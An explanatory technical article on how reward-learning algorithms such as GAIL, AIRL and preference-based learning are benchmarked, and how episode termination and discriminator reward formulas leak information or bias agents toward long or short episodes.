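# Benchmarks for reward-learning algorithms and the environment flaws that distort them

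## How reward-learning algorithms are tested

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what an agent should do from examples of good behaviour, or from judgements about behaviour, instead of being given a hand-written objective. It is meant for tasks whose objective nobody knows how to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person can recognise success at either task, but it is hard to write a formula that defines success in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person.

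Researchers mostly test reward-learning algorithms on tasks whose objective they know exactly, so that they can grade the results. The environments, code and scores in these tests have flaws, and in some tests an agent can do well without learning the objective.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

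CartPole is a standard small example. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, at each step the agent sees four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity), pushes the cart left or right, and receives a reward of +1. An episode starts with the pole nearly vertical and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version).

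The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A policy that drops the pole after 20 steps has a return of 20, and a perfect one has 500. During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted return instead:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when a task could go on for ever. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is about 18.2 for the 20-step episode and about 99.3 for the 500-step episode.

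An environment's reward can be replaced without changing its physics or what counts as sensible behaviour. The Farama Foundation's *cart pole* documentation, for example, offers a second reward, which is 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode terminates. Without discounting, falls at step 20 and step 200 both give a return of −1. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about −0.83 and −0.14, so the agent still has a reason to delay the fall.

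### Learning from demonstrations and from preferences

A reward-learning algorithm learns from evidence about the environment's own reward function, the true reward, without having access to the function itself. This evidence usually consists of demonstrations or preferences. Demonstrations are recordings of an expert performing the task. For CartPole, they list states and the push that the expert chose in each. Preferences are judgements about pairs of segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. For CartPole, a teacher watches two clips of the cart and picks the better one. Demonstrations require somebody who can perform the task, so preferences are useful when people can only recognise a good performance, as may be the case for a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human one.

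Four algorithms recur in the benchmarks.

**Behavioural cloning** fits a policy to the demonstrations without using a reward. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the target. Small mistakes then carry the agent into states the expert never visited, and the errors compound.

**Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL)** comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify pairs of states and actions as the expert's or the learner's, and its output serves as the reward: the learner earns more for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. (Ho and Ermon write this as a cost, log D, where D is high for the learner's own behaviour.)

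**Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL)** keeps GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator but aims to leave a usable reward function behind. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the discriminator a fixed form, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and D is now high for the expert. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), so f serves as the learned reward. GAIL has no counterpart to f because its discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything once training has fully succeeded.

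**Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences**, the method of Christiano and colleagues, runs three processes in parallel. The agent improves its policy using the current learned reward, a teacher compares pairs of one- to two-second segments of the agent's recent behaviour, and supervised learning refits the learned reward to all the teacher's answers so far.

The refitting needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

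P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))]

Here r̂(A) is the learned reward summed over the steps of segment A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two segments' sums. If the sums are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if A's sum is higher by 2, it predicts that the teacher picks A about 88% of the time. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts r̂ to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, because people still make some errors even when the better segment is obvious.

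If two segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and does not change the formula's prediction. These comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

### The hidden-reward protocol

The usual test of any of these algorithms goes as follows.

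1. Take an existing reinforcement-learning environment, such as CartPole or one of the simulated walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its designers have already written a reward function.
2. Hide that reward from the learner.
3. Produce the feedback from the hidden reward. For demonstrations, train an expert on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning and record its episodes. For preferences, let a program answer the queries: it adds up the true reward over each segment and prefers the larger sum. Such a program is a simulated teacher, and some versions make deliberate errors.
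4. Train the learner on this feedback. Apart from behavioural cloning, which works from the recordings alone, the algorithms above also let the learner act in the environment as much as it needs.
5. Run the finished policy and score it by its return under the true reward.

In the demonstration version, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and then hid that reward from the learner, to imitate a situation where nobody has engineered a reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still uses the preference version, labelling synthetic preferences from the true reward and modelling them with Bradley-Terry. Its segments come from imagined behaviour, where the true reward is undefined, so the paper first fits a substitute reward that reproduces the true reward's ranking as closely as possible.

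Raw returns do not compare across environments, so authors often report a normalised return:

(learner's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

On the normalised scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Ho and Ermon used this scale, as did Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) in *imitation*, a library of reference implementations. In Ho and Ermon's results for the 200-step CartPole, random pushes scored 18.64 on average and the expert scored 200. Behavioural cloning scored 72.02 from one demonstration, a normalised return of 0.29, and 188.60 from seven, or 0.94. GAIL scored the full 200 from one demonstration. In work on preferences, the natural reference is an agent trained directly on the true reward, and the aim is to come close to its performance with far less information.

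The protocol is useful because it is fast and exact. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to answer an average query, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per experiment, while a program answers immediately. However, the protocol only covers tasks that already have a reward function and so don't need reward learning. The same researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no reward function, so they could show videos of the result but could not compute a score.

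### Termination and time limits

A CartPole episode can end because the pole fell, or because 500 steps have passed with the pole still standing. The first is called termination, which means that something that happened in the episode ended it. The second is a time limit, also called truncation, which ends the episode after a set number of steps whatever has happened. An environment has a variable horizon if its episodes can terminate early, because their length then depends on the agent's behaviour. In a fixed-horizon environment, every episode has the same length.

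To an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm the difference matters because of how it estimates value. The value v(s) of a state is the discounted return that the agent can expect from there on. Rather than wait for an episode to finish, most algorithms correct this estimate after each step, moving it towards a target that contains their own estimate for the next state s′:

- if the episode terminated: target = r
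- otherwise: target = r + γv(s′)

The second term drops out after a termination because no more reward can be earned. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that the term must stay when an episode ends only because of a time limit, at least if the limit is a convenience for training and not part of the task.

In CartPole, a policy that never drops the pole earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the value of any balanced state is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The correct target at step 500, the time limit, is 1 + 0.99 × 100, which is also 100, but a program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1. The four observed numbers don't include the time, so a balanced state at step 500 looks just like one at step 50, and its estimated value settles somewhere between the two targets. The problem gets worse as the agent improves,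 because a better agent reaches the limit more often. With the correct rule, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps, and the resulting policy hopped for at least a million steps.

When a task itself lasts a fixed time, the time limit is part of the environment, and Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time remains. A Hopper with that information learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a car race over a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing if the car would crash a moment later, but if the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

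For years the standard software blurred the two cases. OpenAI Gym, the common interface for reinforcement-learning environments, reported the end of an episode by a single flag, `done`, and put the reason in a side field that many programmers ignored. When the maintainers checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a widely taught algorithm, in July 2022, only one handled the distinction correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Gym version 0.26 and its successor Gymnasium therefore return two flags:

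`observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)`

The value estimate should include expected future rewards after `truncated` but not after `terminated`. The maintainers rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because nobody would then have noticed the error.

### When a high score is evidence

Concealing the reward hides only one of the five outputs in that line of code. The learner can still receive `terminated`. In CartPole, this flag is set when the pole falls or the cart moves too far from the center, and that rule comes close to describing the task.

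Christiano and colleagues recognised this leak through termination in 2017 and removed variable-length episodes from their experiments. They said they wanted feedback to be the agent's only guidance about what to do. In the robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty in the true reward for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from feedback.

Even without a leak, a return measures only how well a policy behaves, and a policy can behave well without a good learned reward. Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL on the standard tasks, although GAIL recovers no reward function. They conceded that such experiments are, in a sense, "testing on the training set". They found a large difference when they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −58.8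 on the damaged one. A new policy, trained on the damaged robot with a reward that AIRL had learned from the intact one, scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

A high score is therefore evidence of reward learning only if the test rules out other causes, whether features of the environment, the algorithm's built-in tendencies or the way researchers tuned it.

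## How the end of an episode reveals the task

A time limit is the same for every policy, but termination depends on someone's judgement about which states are good or bad. It typically happens when the agent reaches a goal or fails, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A learner that can tell when its episodes end therefore receives part of that judgement. This termination leak is a side channel, meaning a route other than demonstrations or preferences by which information about the true reward reaches the learner.

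### Why designers end episodes early

CartPole terminates on failure, when the pole falls, but MountainCar, another small standard environment, terminates on success, when the car reaches the top of a hill. The car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the slope directly, so the agent has to rock it back and forth to build up enough speed. The true reward is −1 per step, and a time limit stops the attempt after 200 steps.

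Ending an episode early saves computation. If the pole falls at step 20, nothing the agent does in the remaining 480 steps can change the outcome, and those steps would only dilute the training data. The maintainers of the imitation library give this reason in its documentation. They add that someone has to design the termination conditions by hand for each environment, which is why the conditions carry so much information about the reward.

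Researchers have considerable discretion in setting termination conditions for simulated robots, and the limits they choose reflect how they think the robot should move. The standard Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, never terminates. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper about ordinary reinforcement learning with a recovery policy, adds a fall rule to Half-Cheetah in order to count falls. It also changes the rule for Ant, a four-legged robot, so that episodes terminate when the torso's height leaves the range 0.3 to 1.5 instead of the standard 0.2 to 1.0.

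### Solving a task with a constant reward

Suppose that a reward-learning algorithm has learned nothing, and its learned reward is the same number c in every state. An episode of T steps then has the discounted return

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

The fraction grows with T, so the agent gets the highest return from the longest episode if c is positive and from the shortest if c is negative. The size of c only rescales the returns, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

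The table shows this calculation for γ = 0.99. The last column shows the same behaviour in a fixed-horizon version of each environment, where every episode runs to the time limit.

| Environment and constant | What the agent does | Return with termination | Return at a fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, c = +1 | drops the pole at step 20 | 18.2 | 99.3 |
| CartPole, c = +1 | balances for all 500 steps | 99.3 | 99.3 |
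| MountainCar, c = −1 | reaches the top at step 110 | −66.9 | −86.6 |
| MountainCar, c = −1 | never reaches the top in 200 steps | −86.6 | −86.6 |

When episodes can terminate early, a constant reward c with the right sign ranks the good policy above the bad one in both environments, because the true reward per step is +1 in CartPole and −1 in MountainCar. The learner only needs to get the sign right. With the wrong sign, the best policy in CartPole (c = −1) drops the pole as fast as possible, and the best policy in MountainCar (c = +1) stays off the summit. With a fixed horizon, all policies have the same return, so a constant reward cannot distinguish between them.

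In CartPole with c = +1 and a policy that never drops the pole, the target is about 100 for an ordinary step and 1 for a step on which the pole falls. The learned reward adds 1 to both targets. The difference of about 99 comes from the value estimate for the next state, which the `terminated` flag removes from the target when the pole falls.

One bit of information does not make the control problem easy. An agent in MountainCar that has never reached the top has seen only episodes with a return of −86.6, and it must reach the top by chance before it has anything to learn from. An agent trained on the true reward has the same difficulty.

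When an algorithm learns from preferences between segments of equal length, the comparisons do not determine the zero point of the learned reward, so the reward's sign is unreliable. In a variable-horizon environment, the agent's behaviour may depend on that zero point, which a normalisation step in the code can set.

### An untrained discriminator on Hopper

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested a constant reward on Hopper, whose episodes end when the robot falls. The experiment used no demonstrations and an untrained GAIL discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action. An agent trained on the resulting reward reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's.

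In the version of GAIL they used, the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. With D fixed at 0.5, the reward on every step is c = −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A Hopper that falls after 20 steps therefore has a discounted return of 12.6, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps has 69.3, so the agent's only incentive was to stay upright.

The score of 1,000 fits this explanation. Hopper's true reward gives the robot 1 point for each step on which it has not fallen, plus a term for forward speed and minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that merely stood still would score about 1,000. The agent reached this score because the termination leak taught it to survive and the true reward includes a bonus for survival.

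The untrained discriminator also beat behavioural cloning, which did use demonstrations. This is less impressive than it sounds because Kostrikov and colleagues, following Ho and Ermon, kept only every twentieth step of the expert's recordings to make imitation harder. They note that cloning competes with GAIL when it has the full recordings. The comparison with the expert is more telling. They say it is hard to credit a policy's performance to GAIL's learned reward when the agent can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward.

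*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) also reports scores near 1,000. It tested Random Expert Distillation, a method whose reward is always positive and is highest where the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrations. The method scored 1,056.5 on Hopper and 1,005.5 on Ant, or 28% and 21% of the experts' returns. On Half-Cheetah, which has neither a termination condition nor a survival bonus, it scored −0.2, against 4,159.8 for the expert. A robot that stood still would get roughly these scores in all three environments, though the scores alone don't prove that the robots did so. If they did, the same failure looks like partial success on Hopper and Ant and total failure on Half-Cheetah. The method evidently learned more on Walker2d and Humanoid, two other robots that can fall, where it scored 2,372.8 and 6,012.0.

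### The "done" signal in Atari games

Researchers who study curiosity met the same problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the game's score. The agent's only reward was the error of a network that predicted what would happen next, so the agent did best by seeking out whatever the network could not yet predict. To find out what curiosity alone could achieve, the researchers had to exclude every other source of guidance, including the signal that an episode is over ("done", in the code).

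One example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life whenever the ball gets past the paddle. An artificial reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, because a player who keeps the ball in play longer also breaks more bricks. Unlike in CartPole, this constant is not the true reward. With negative rewards, the agent tries to end the game as fast as it can.

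Burda and colleagues removed this signal by continuing to count future reward in the value estimate after a death, so that, in their words, "death is just another transition to the agent". A constant reward c per step then gives every state the value c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. They say that earlier experiments without external rewards had neglected this point.

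The curious agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well and earned little curiosity reward there. They outscored a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program represented the screen. Game designers arrange their games so that exploring brings points, so an agent can score above chance with no information about the reward. Tests of reward learning therefore need caution even after the termination leak is removed.

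### When an episode can end well or badly

A reward that is always positive or always negative works only if all terminations in an environment are good or all are bad. Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, tested this with a version of GAIL that learns from images without seeing the expert's actions. She removed the part of the training loss that involves the expert's demonstrations, so the network learned to give everything a negative reward. In a set of small mazes and 3D rooms where an episode terminates only on success, the agent with the broken loss learned the tasks quickly, while the intact algorithm failed. She suggests that the attempt to match the expert interfered with the leaked signal. The broken loss did not work in a room where the agent can reach the goal or step into lava, because a negative reward pushes the agent to end the episode quickly and either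 outcome ends it.

Her experiment is harder to interpret than the one on Hopper. When she used plain constants as the reward, the agents did not learn, contrary to the theory. She lists three possible reasons: the difficulty of learning from images, insufficient tuning and the choice of discount factor. The network's output changed during training, so it may have supplied something that a constant does not.

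Lunar Lander also has endings of both kinds. The agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad between two flags. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent gains points under the true reward for approaching the pad and slowing down, loses points for tilting and using the engines, and receives +100 for landing or −100 for crashing. A return of 200 counts as solving the task.

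Wang and colleagues collected ten demonstrations from a human player and trained several algorithms in three versions of the environment. In the default version, an episode ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands. In the "goal-terminal" version, only a successful landing ends it. In the "no-terminal" version, every episode runs to the time limit. They compared GAIL with their own algorithm, SAIL, which multiplies GAIL's reward by a measure of how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Each algorithm also has a bounded variant, whose basic reward stays between 0 and 1. The table gives average returns over 50 test runs. The human player averaged 253.58.

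| Algorithm | Default (crash, out of view, landing) | Goal-terminal (landing only) | No-terminal (time limit only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 100.38 | not reported | 100.38 |
| GAIL | 258.30 | −7.16 | −69.33 or 169.73 |
| GAIL, bounded | 250.53 | 4.16 | 169.73 or −69.33 |
| SAIL | 257.02 | 261.07 | 237.96 |
| SAIL, bounded | 262.97 | 252.07 | 256.83 |

Two of the entries are uncertain because they are swapped between the paper's main text and its appendix. For the no-terminal version, the main text lists 169.73 for GAIL and −69.33 for the bounded variant, and the appendix lists the reverse. Either way, both variants matched the expert in the default version and fell well short of it in the no-terminal version. Wang and colleagues observed that GAIL in that version landed from some starting positions and hovered at the goal from others.

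The goal-terminal column isolates the effect of endings that signal failure. It differs from the default only in that crashing and flying out of view no longer stop the episode, and GAIL's average drops from 258.30 to −7.16. Wang and colleagues likewise explain the default result by saying that an early end after a crash is a natural signal that teaches the agent not to crash. Behavioural cloning scores the same with and without endings, as expected, because it doesn't learn from how its own episodes end.

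Even so, episode endings can't fully explain the agents' success in Lunar Lander, unlike in CartPole. GAIL's reward was positive in these runs, and a constant positive reward would favor hovering over landing in the default version too, because landing also stops the reward. The agents still landed in that version, so the demonstrations must have contributed. SAIL's scores confirm that ten demonstrations contained enough information for an agent to learn to land without using the endings.

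Part of GAIL's drop may have another cause. When episodes don't end after a crash, the training data probably fill up with steps in which the craft is already wrecked, which slows learning for any algorithm. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the altered versions, so it doesn't measure how much harder those versions are.

### Real tasks also end

One can object that this is too strict. Robots also fall over outside simulators, and real jobs get finished, so a learner that exploits endings is only using information it would have in practice.

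This is right for some endings. A robot, for example, can detect its own fall with a tilt sensor. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses such endings to train agents to reach goals without failing in navigation and locomotion tasks. The agents learn from what the paper calls "the one-bit failure signal provided by termination", which it counts as supervision, including in its title.

The objection is much weaker when an episode ends because the task has succeeded. To stop an episode when a table is clean, somebody has to write a program that recognises a clean table, and that program is already most of the reward function. The benchmark environments come with these programs built in. The imitation library's maintainers point out that real tasks usually don't have such informative termination conditions.

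How much an ending reveals also varies a great deal, and there is a way to measure it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose human supervisor presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong, which ends the episode. They consider all the policies that trigger as few stops as possible, and ask how far apart the best and the worst of them are under the true reward:

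sup ⟨d − d′, r*⟩

Here d and d′ describe how often two such policies visit each state and action, and r* is the true reward. A smaller gap means that the stops reveal more. The gap is zero if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy's, because only the best policy remains. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, nearly every policy remains. In the paper's Lunar Lander example, the supervisor stops the craft when it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent that has learned only to avoid being stopped stays away from the ground.

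By the same measure, the end of an episode reveals more of the task in some benchmarks than in others. In CartPole, every policy that never drops the pole earns the full return, so the gap between their returns is zero and the ending reveals the whole task. In Hopper, a policy that stands still without falling earns about 1,000 points, while an expert that also never falls earns about 3,800. The ending therefore reveals that the agent must not fall, but most of the task remains to be learned.

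imitation's maintainers recommend evaluating reward learning only in fixed-horizon environments, but they allow an exception along these lines. If the termination condition is trivial and the target behaviour is complex, a variable horizon may be acceptable. Their example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube, with episodes that end if it falls over. Knowing that it should not fall helps the robot a little and tells it nothing about the cube. They add that researchers who rely on the exception should disclose the side channel prominently.

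A recent experiment comes close to their example. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot learns from 30 human-collected demonstrations to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. An episode ends at the maximum length or when the robot's base touches the ground, and a trial counts as a success only if the robot grasps and lifts the object before then. A policy that had learned only to stay upright would have a success rate of zero, so the termination rule alone cannot explain the score. The choice of score matters as much as the termination rule, because with a bonus for each step upright, as in Hopper, the same policy would have looked partly successful.

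### Variable horizons in recent papers

Researchers have known about the leak since at least 2017, when Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report results on CartPole, MountainCar and Lunar Lander.

*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of inferring a reward from demonstrations. For each learned reward, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch and scored it under the true reward. In CartPole, all three scored 500.00 ± 0.00, the same as the expert. CartPole gives 1 point per step, so a random policy's score of 22.47 means that its episodes lasted about 22 steps and still ended when the pole fell. The true reward is therefore +1 at every step until the episode ends, and a policy trained on a constant reward of +1 could have scored the same 500.

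Training a new policy is a stricter test than scoring the original one, but the endings still leak the task because the new policy trains in the same environment. The paper also reports how closely each learned reward's ranking of whole episodes matches the true reward's, with correlations between 0.870 and 0.901. In CartPole the true return is the length of the episode, so a constant reward of +1 would rank episodes perfectly and beat all three learned rewards. Only the third measure, the probability the new policy assigns to the expert's actions, can distinguish the methods from a constant here, and the methods differ widely on it.

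Other papers set the sign of the reward by hand. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, a 2026 paper on robot manipulation, describes how to shift a learned reward so that it is always negative in tasks that end on success, because an agent with positive rewards would put off finishing. This is sensible if the aim is a working robot, but in a benchmark it gives the algorithm the reward's sign, which is the one bit of information that the simplest environments test for.

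In *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), the training loss may have given the learner the sign of the reward. The paper compares AIRL with a version that adds supervised learning, on six standard environments including MountainCar, Lunar Lander and Ant. In MountainCar, AIRL's learned reward favoured pushing right almost regardless of the car's position and speed, and agents trained on it never learned to rock back and forth, so a badly wrong learned reward can override the leak. The hybrid method has an optional term, presented as a guard against distorted rewards, that pulls the learned reward towards the true reward on the expert's steps. In a series of runs on MountainCar, a moderate weight on this term improved the result. The true reward in MountainCar is −1 on every step, so the term was pulling the learned reward towards a negative constant, which is all an agent needs to solve the task.

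## Why learned rewards favour long or short episodes

In a variable-horizon environment, an agent with a constant reward can do well if the constant has the right sign. That sign often comes from the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward, or from a normalisation step, rather than from the demonstrations or preferences. The agent then prolongs episodes or cuts them short regardless of the data. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use "survival bias" for the tendency to prolong episodes and "early termination bias" for the tendency to cut them short.

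### Three rewards from one discriminator

In GAIL and related algorithms, the learner's reward always rises with D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Three formulas for this reward are in common use.

| Reward | Range | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | never below 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | never above 0 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
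| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | either sign | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank individual steps in the same order. They differ in how one more step compares with the end of the episode.

To make that comparison, it helps to treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. An episode that terminates after T steps then has the return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T + γ^T · r_abs / (1 − γ)

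where r_abs is the reward for each step in the absorbing state. Adding a constant c to every reward, including r_abs, raises every return by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. What matters is whether the other rewards lie above or below r_abs.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the absorbing-state reward r_abs is 0 by definition, and designers choose the other rewards accordingly. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that GAIL and AIRL also set it to 0, usually without stating it, although their rewards come from a network that was never trained on the absorbing state. They do this by leaving the next state's value out of the value target when an episode terminates.

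With the positive reward, continuing an episode is always at least as good as ending it. This helps in Hopper, where an agent rewarded by an untrained discriminator earned a third of the expert's return, but it discourages an agent from finishing a task.

With the negative reward log D, every extra step lowers the agent's return. Suppose that a Hopper agent already imitates the expert so well that D = 0.5 at every step, and that γ = 0.99. Staying upright for ever gives a return of −0.693/0.01 = −69.3, while falling on the next step ends the episode with a return of log D for that step. Falling therefore gives the higher return unless D for the fall is below about 10⁻³⁰, and a trained classifier is unlikely to output a value that small.

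The neutral reward, which AIRL uses, is 0 when D = 0.5, so it has no bias once the learner imitates perfectly. Early in training, however, the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. At D = 0.1 the reward is −2.20 per step, and Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents at this stage commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

The same paper notes that a researcher has to know something about the true reward to choose a suitable formula. The choice can therefore pass information about that reward to the learner. For example, a researcher who tries positive and negative rewards on a benchmark and keeps the better one has told the learner whether ending an episode is good or bad.

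### A loop that beats the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with an environment of three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal. The agent starts in s₁, from which it can only move to s₂. From s₂ it can move back to s₁ or to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ to the goal. A second policy goes back to s₁ once before reaching the goal.

A perfectly trained discriminator outputs

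D = expert's share / (expert's share + learner's share)

where a share is the fraction of a policy's steps that consist of the given move. The expert makes two moves, once each. The looping policy makes four, two of which are from s₁ to s₂.

| Move | Expert's share | Looping policy's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| s₂ to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
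| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two policies have these returns:

- expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78
- one loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The agent earns more by looping than by copying the demonstration exactly. Moving back to s₁ doesn't lower its total reward, because the lowest possible reward is 0, and the agent can then collect the reward for moving to s₂ again. The paper gives the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Using base 10 instead of natural logarithms divides both rewards by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratio or which behaviour earns more.

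The expert's path has the higher return only if

r(s₁ to s₂) < r(s₂ to goal) × (1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 0.022, far below 0.693. The inequality holds only for γ below about 0.73, which gives a much shorter planning horizon than these benchmarks use.

More training doesn't solve the problem quickly. However many loops the policy makes, half its moves are from s₁ to s₂, so D for that move stays at 1/2 and its reward at 0.693. The reward for reaching the goal does rise as the final move becomes rarer, and is log(k + 2) when the policy makes k loops per episode. At 100 loops, that reward is 4.6, still far less than the 34.5 that looping forever from s₂ is worth.

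Jena and colleagues reach a similar result for a demonstration of any length. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions for a return of γR/(1 − γ²). The return from looping is at least as high as the return from finishing whenever γ ≥ 0.618, and almost 50 times as high at γ = 0.99.

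### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues, fixes this by learning r_abs instead of leaving it at 0.

1. Add one number to the description of every state, as an indicator. It is 0 in ordinary states. In the absorbing state it is 1, and all the other numbers are 0.
2. When an episode terminates, redirect its last step into the absorbing state and append a step from the absorbing state to itself. Do this for the expert's recordings and for the learner's own episodes.
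3. Train the discriminator on all these steps, so that it also produces a reward for the absorbing state.
4. Include the value of the absorbing state when training the policy.

In the three-state example, the expert's recording then has three steps and the looping policy's has five. D becomes 5/11 for the move to s₂ and 5/8 for both the move to the goal and the absorbing state. The positive reward is now 0.61 for moving to s₂ and 0.98 for reaching the goal and for every step afterwards. The expert's path returns 97.7, one loop returns 96.4 and endless looping returns 30.5. The reward is still never negative, but it no longer favours delay, because steps after the goal now earn reward too.

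In principle, the value of the absorbing state can be calculated directly as r_abs/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable than estimating the value with the value network.

They tested the repair on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People gave the demonstrations by controlling the gripper in virtual reality, so the demonstrations were noisy and sometimes inefficient. With the positive reward and no repair, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. DAC learned quickly from the same kind of data. The experiment supports the explanation well because these tasks end on success, where a positive reward should fail.

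The researchers also ran AIRL's discriminator with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They conclude that rewards with negative values need this learned reward too, because agents otherwise end episodes early to avoid the negative reward at each step.

### Why the leak remains

The repair removes the algorithm's bias but not the termination leak, which is a property of the environment. A repaired algorithm still receives the designers' judgement about when an episode is over, now as a clearly labelled input.

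The repaired algorithm can solve both CartPole and MountainCar even if its discriminator ignores everything except the absorbing-state indicator. In CartPole, the expert's recordings run to the time limit and never contain the absorbing state, while the learner's early episodes do. The discriminator therefore gives the absorbing state a very low reward, and the agent learns to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, every successful demonstration ends in the absorbing state and the learner's failed attempts don't, so the absorbing state gets a high reward and the agent learns to reach the top. An algorithm with a fixed bias toward long or short episodes would get one of these environments wrong.

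Demonstrations show the agent whether the expert's episodes end, but the environment still supplies the rule that separates a fallen pole from a leaning one. With a fixed horizon, the discriminator would have to find that boundary in the pole's angle.

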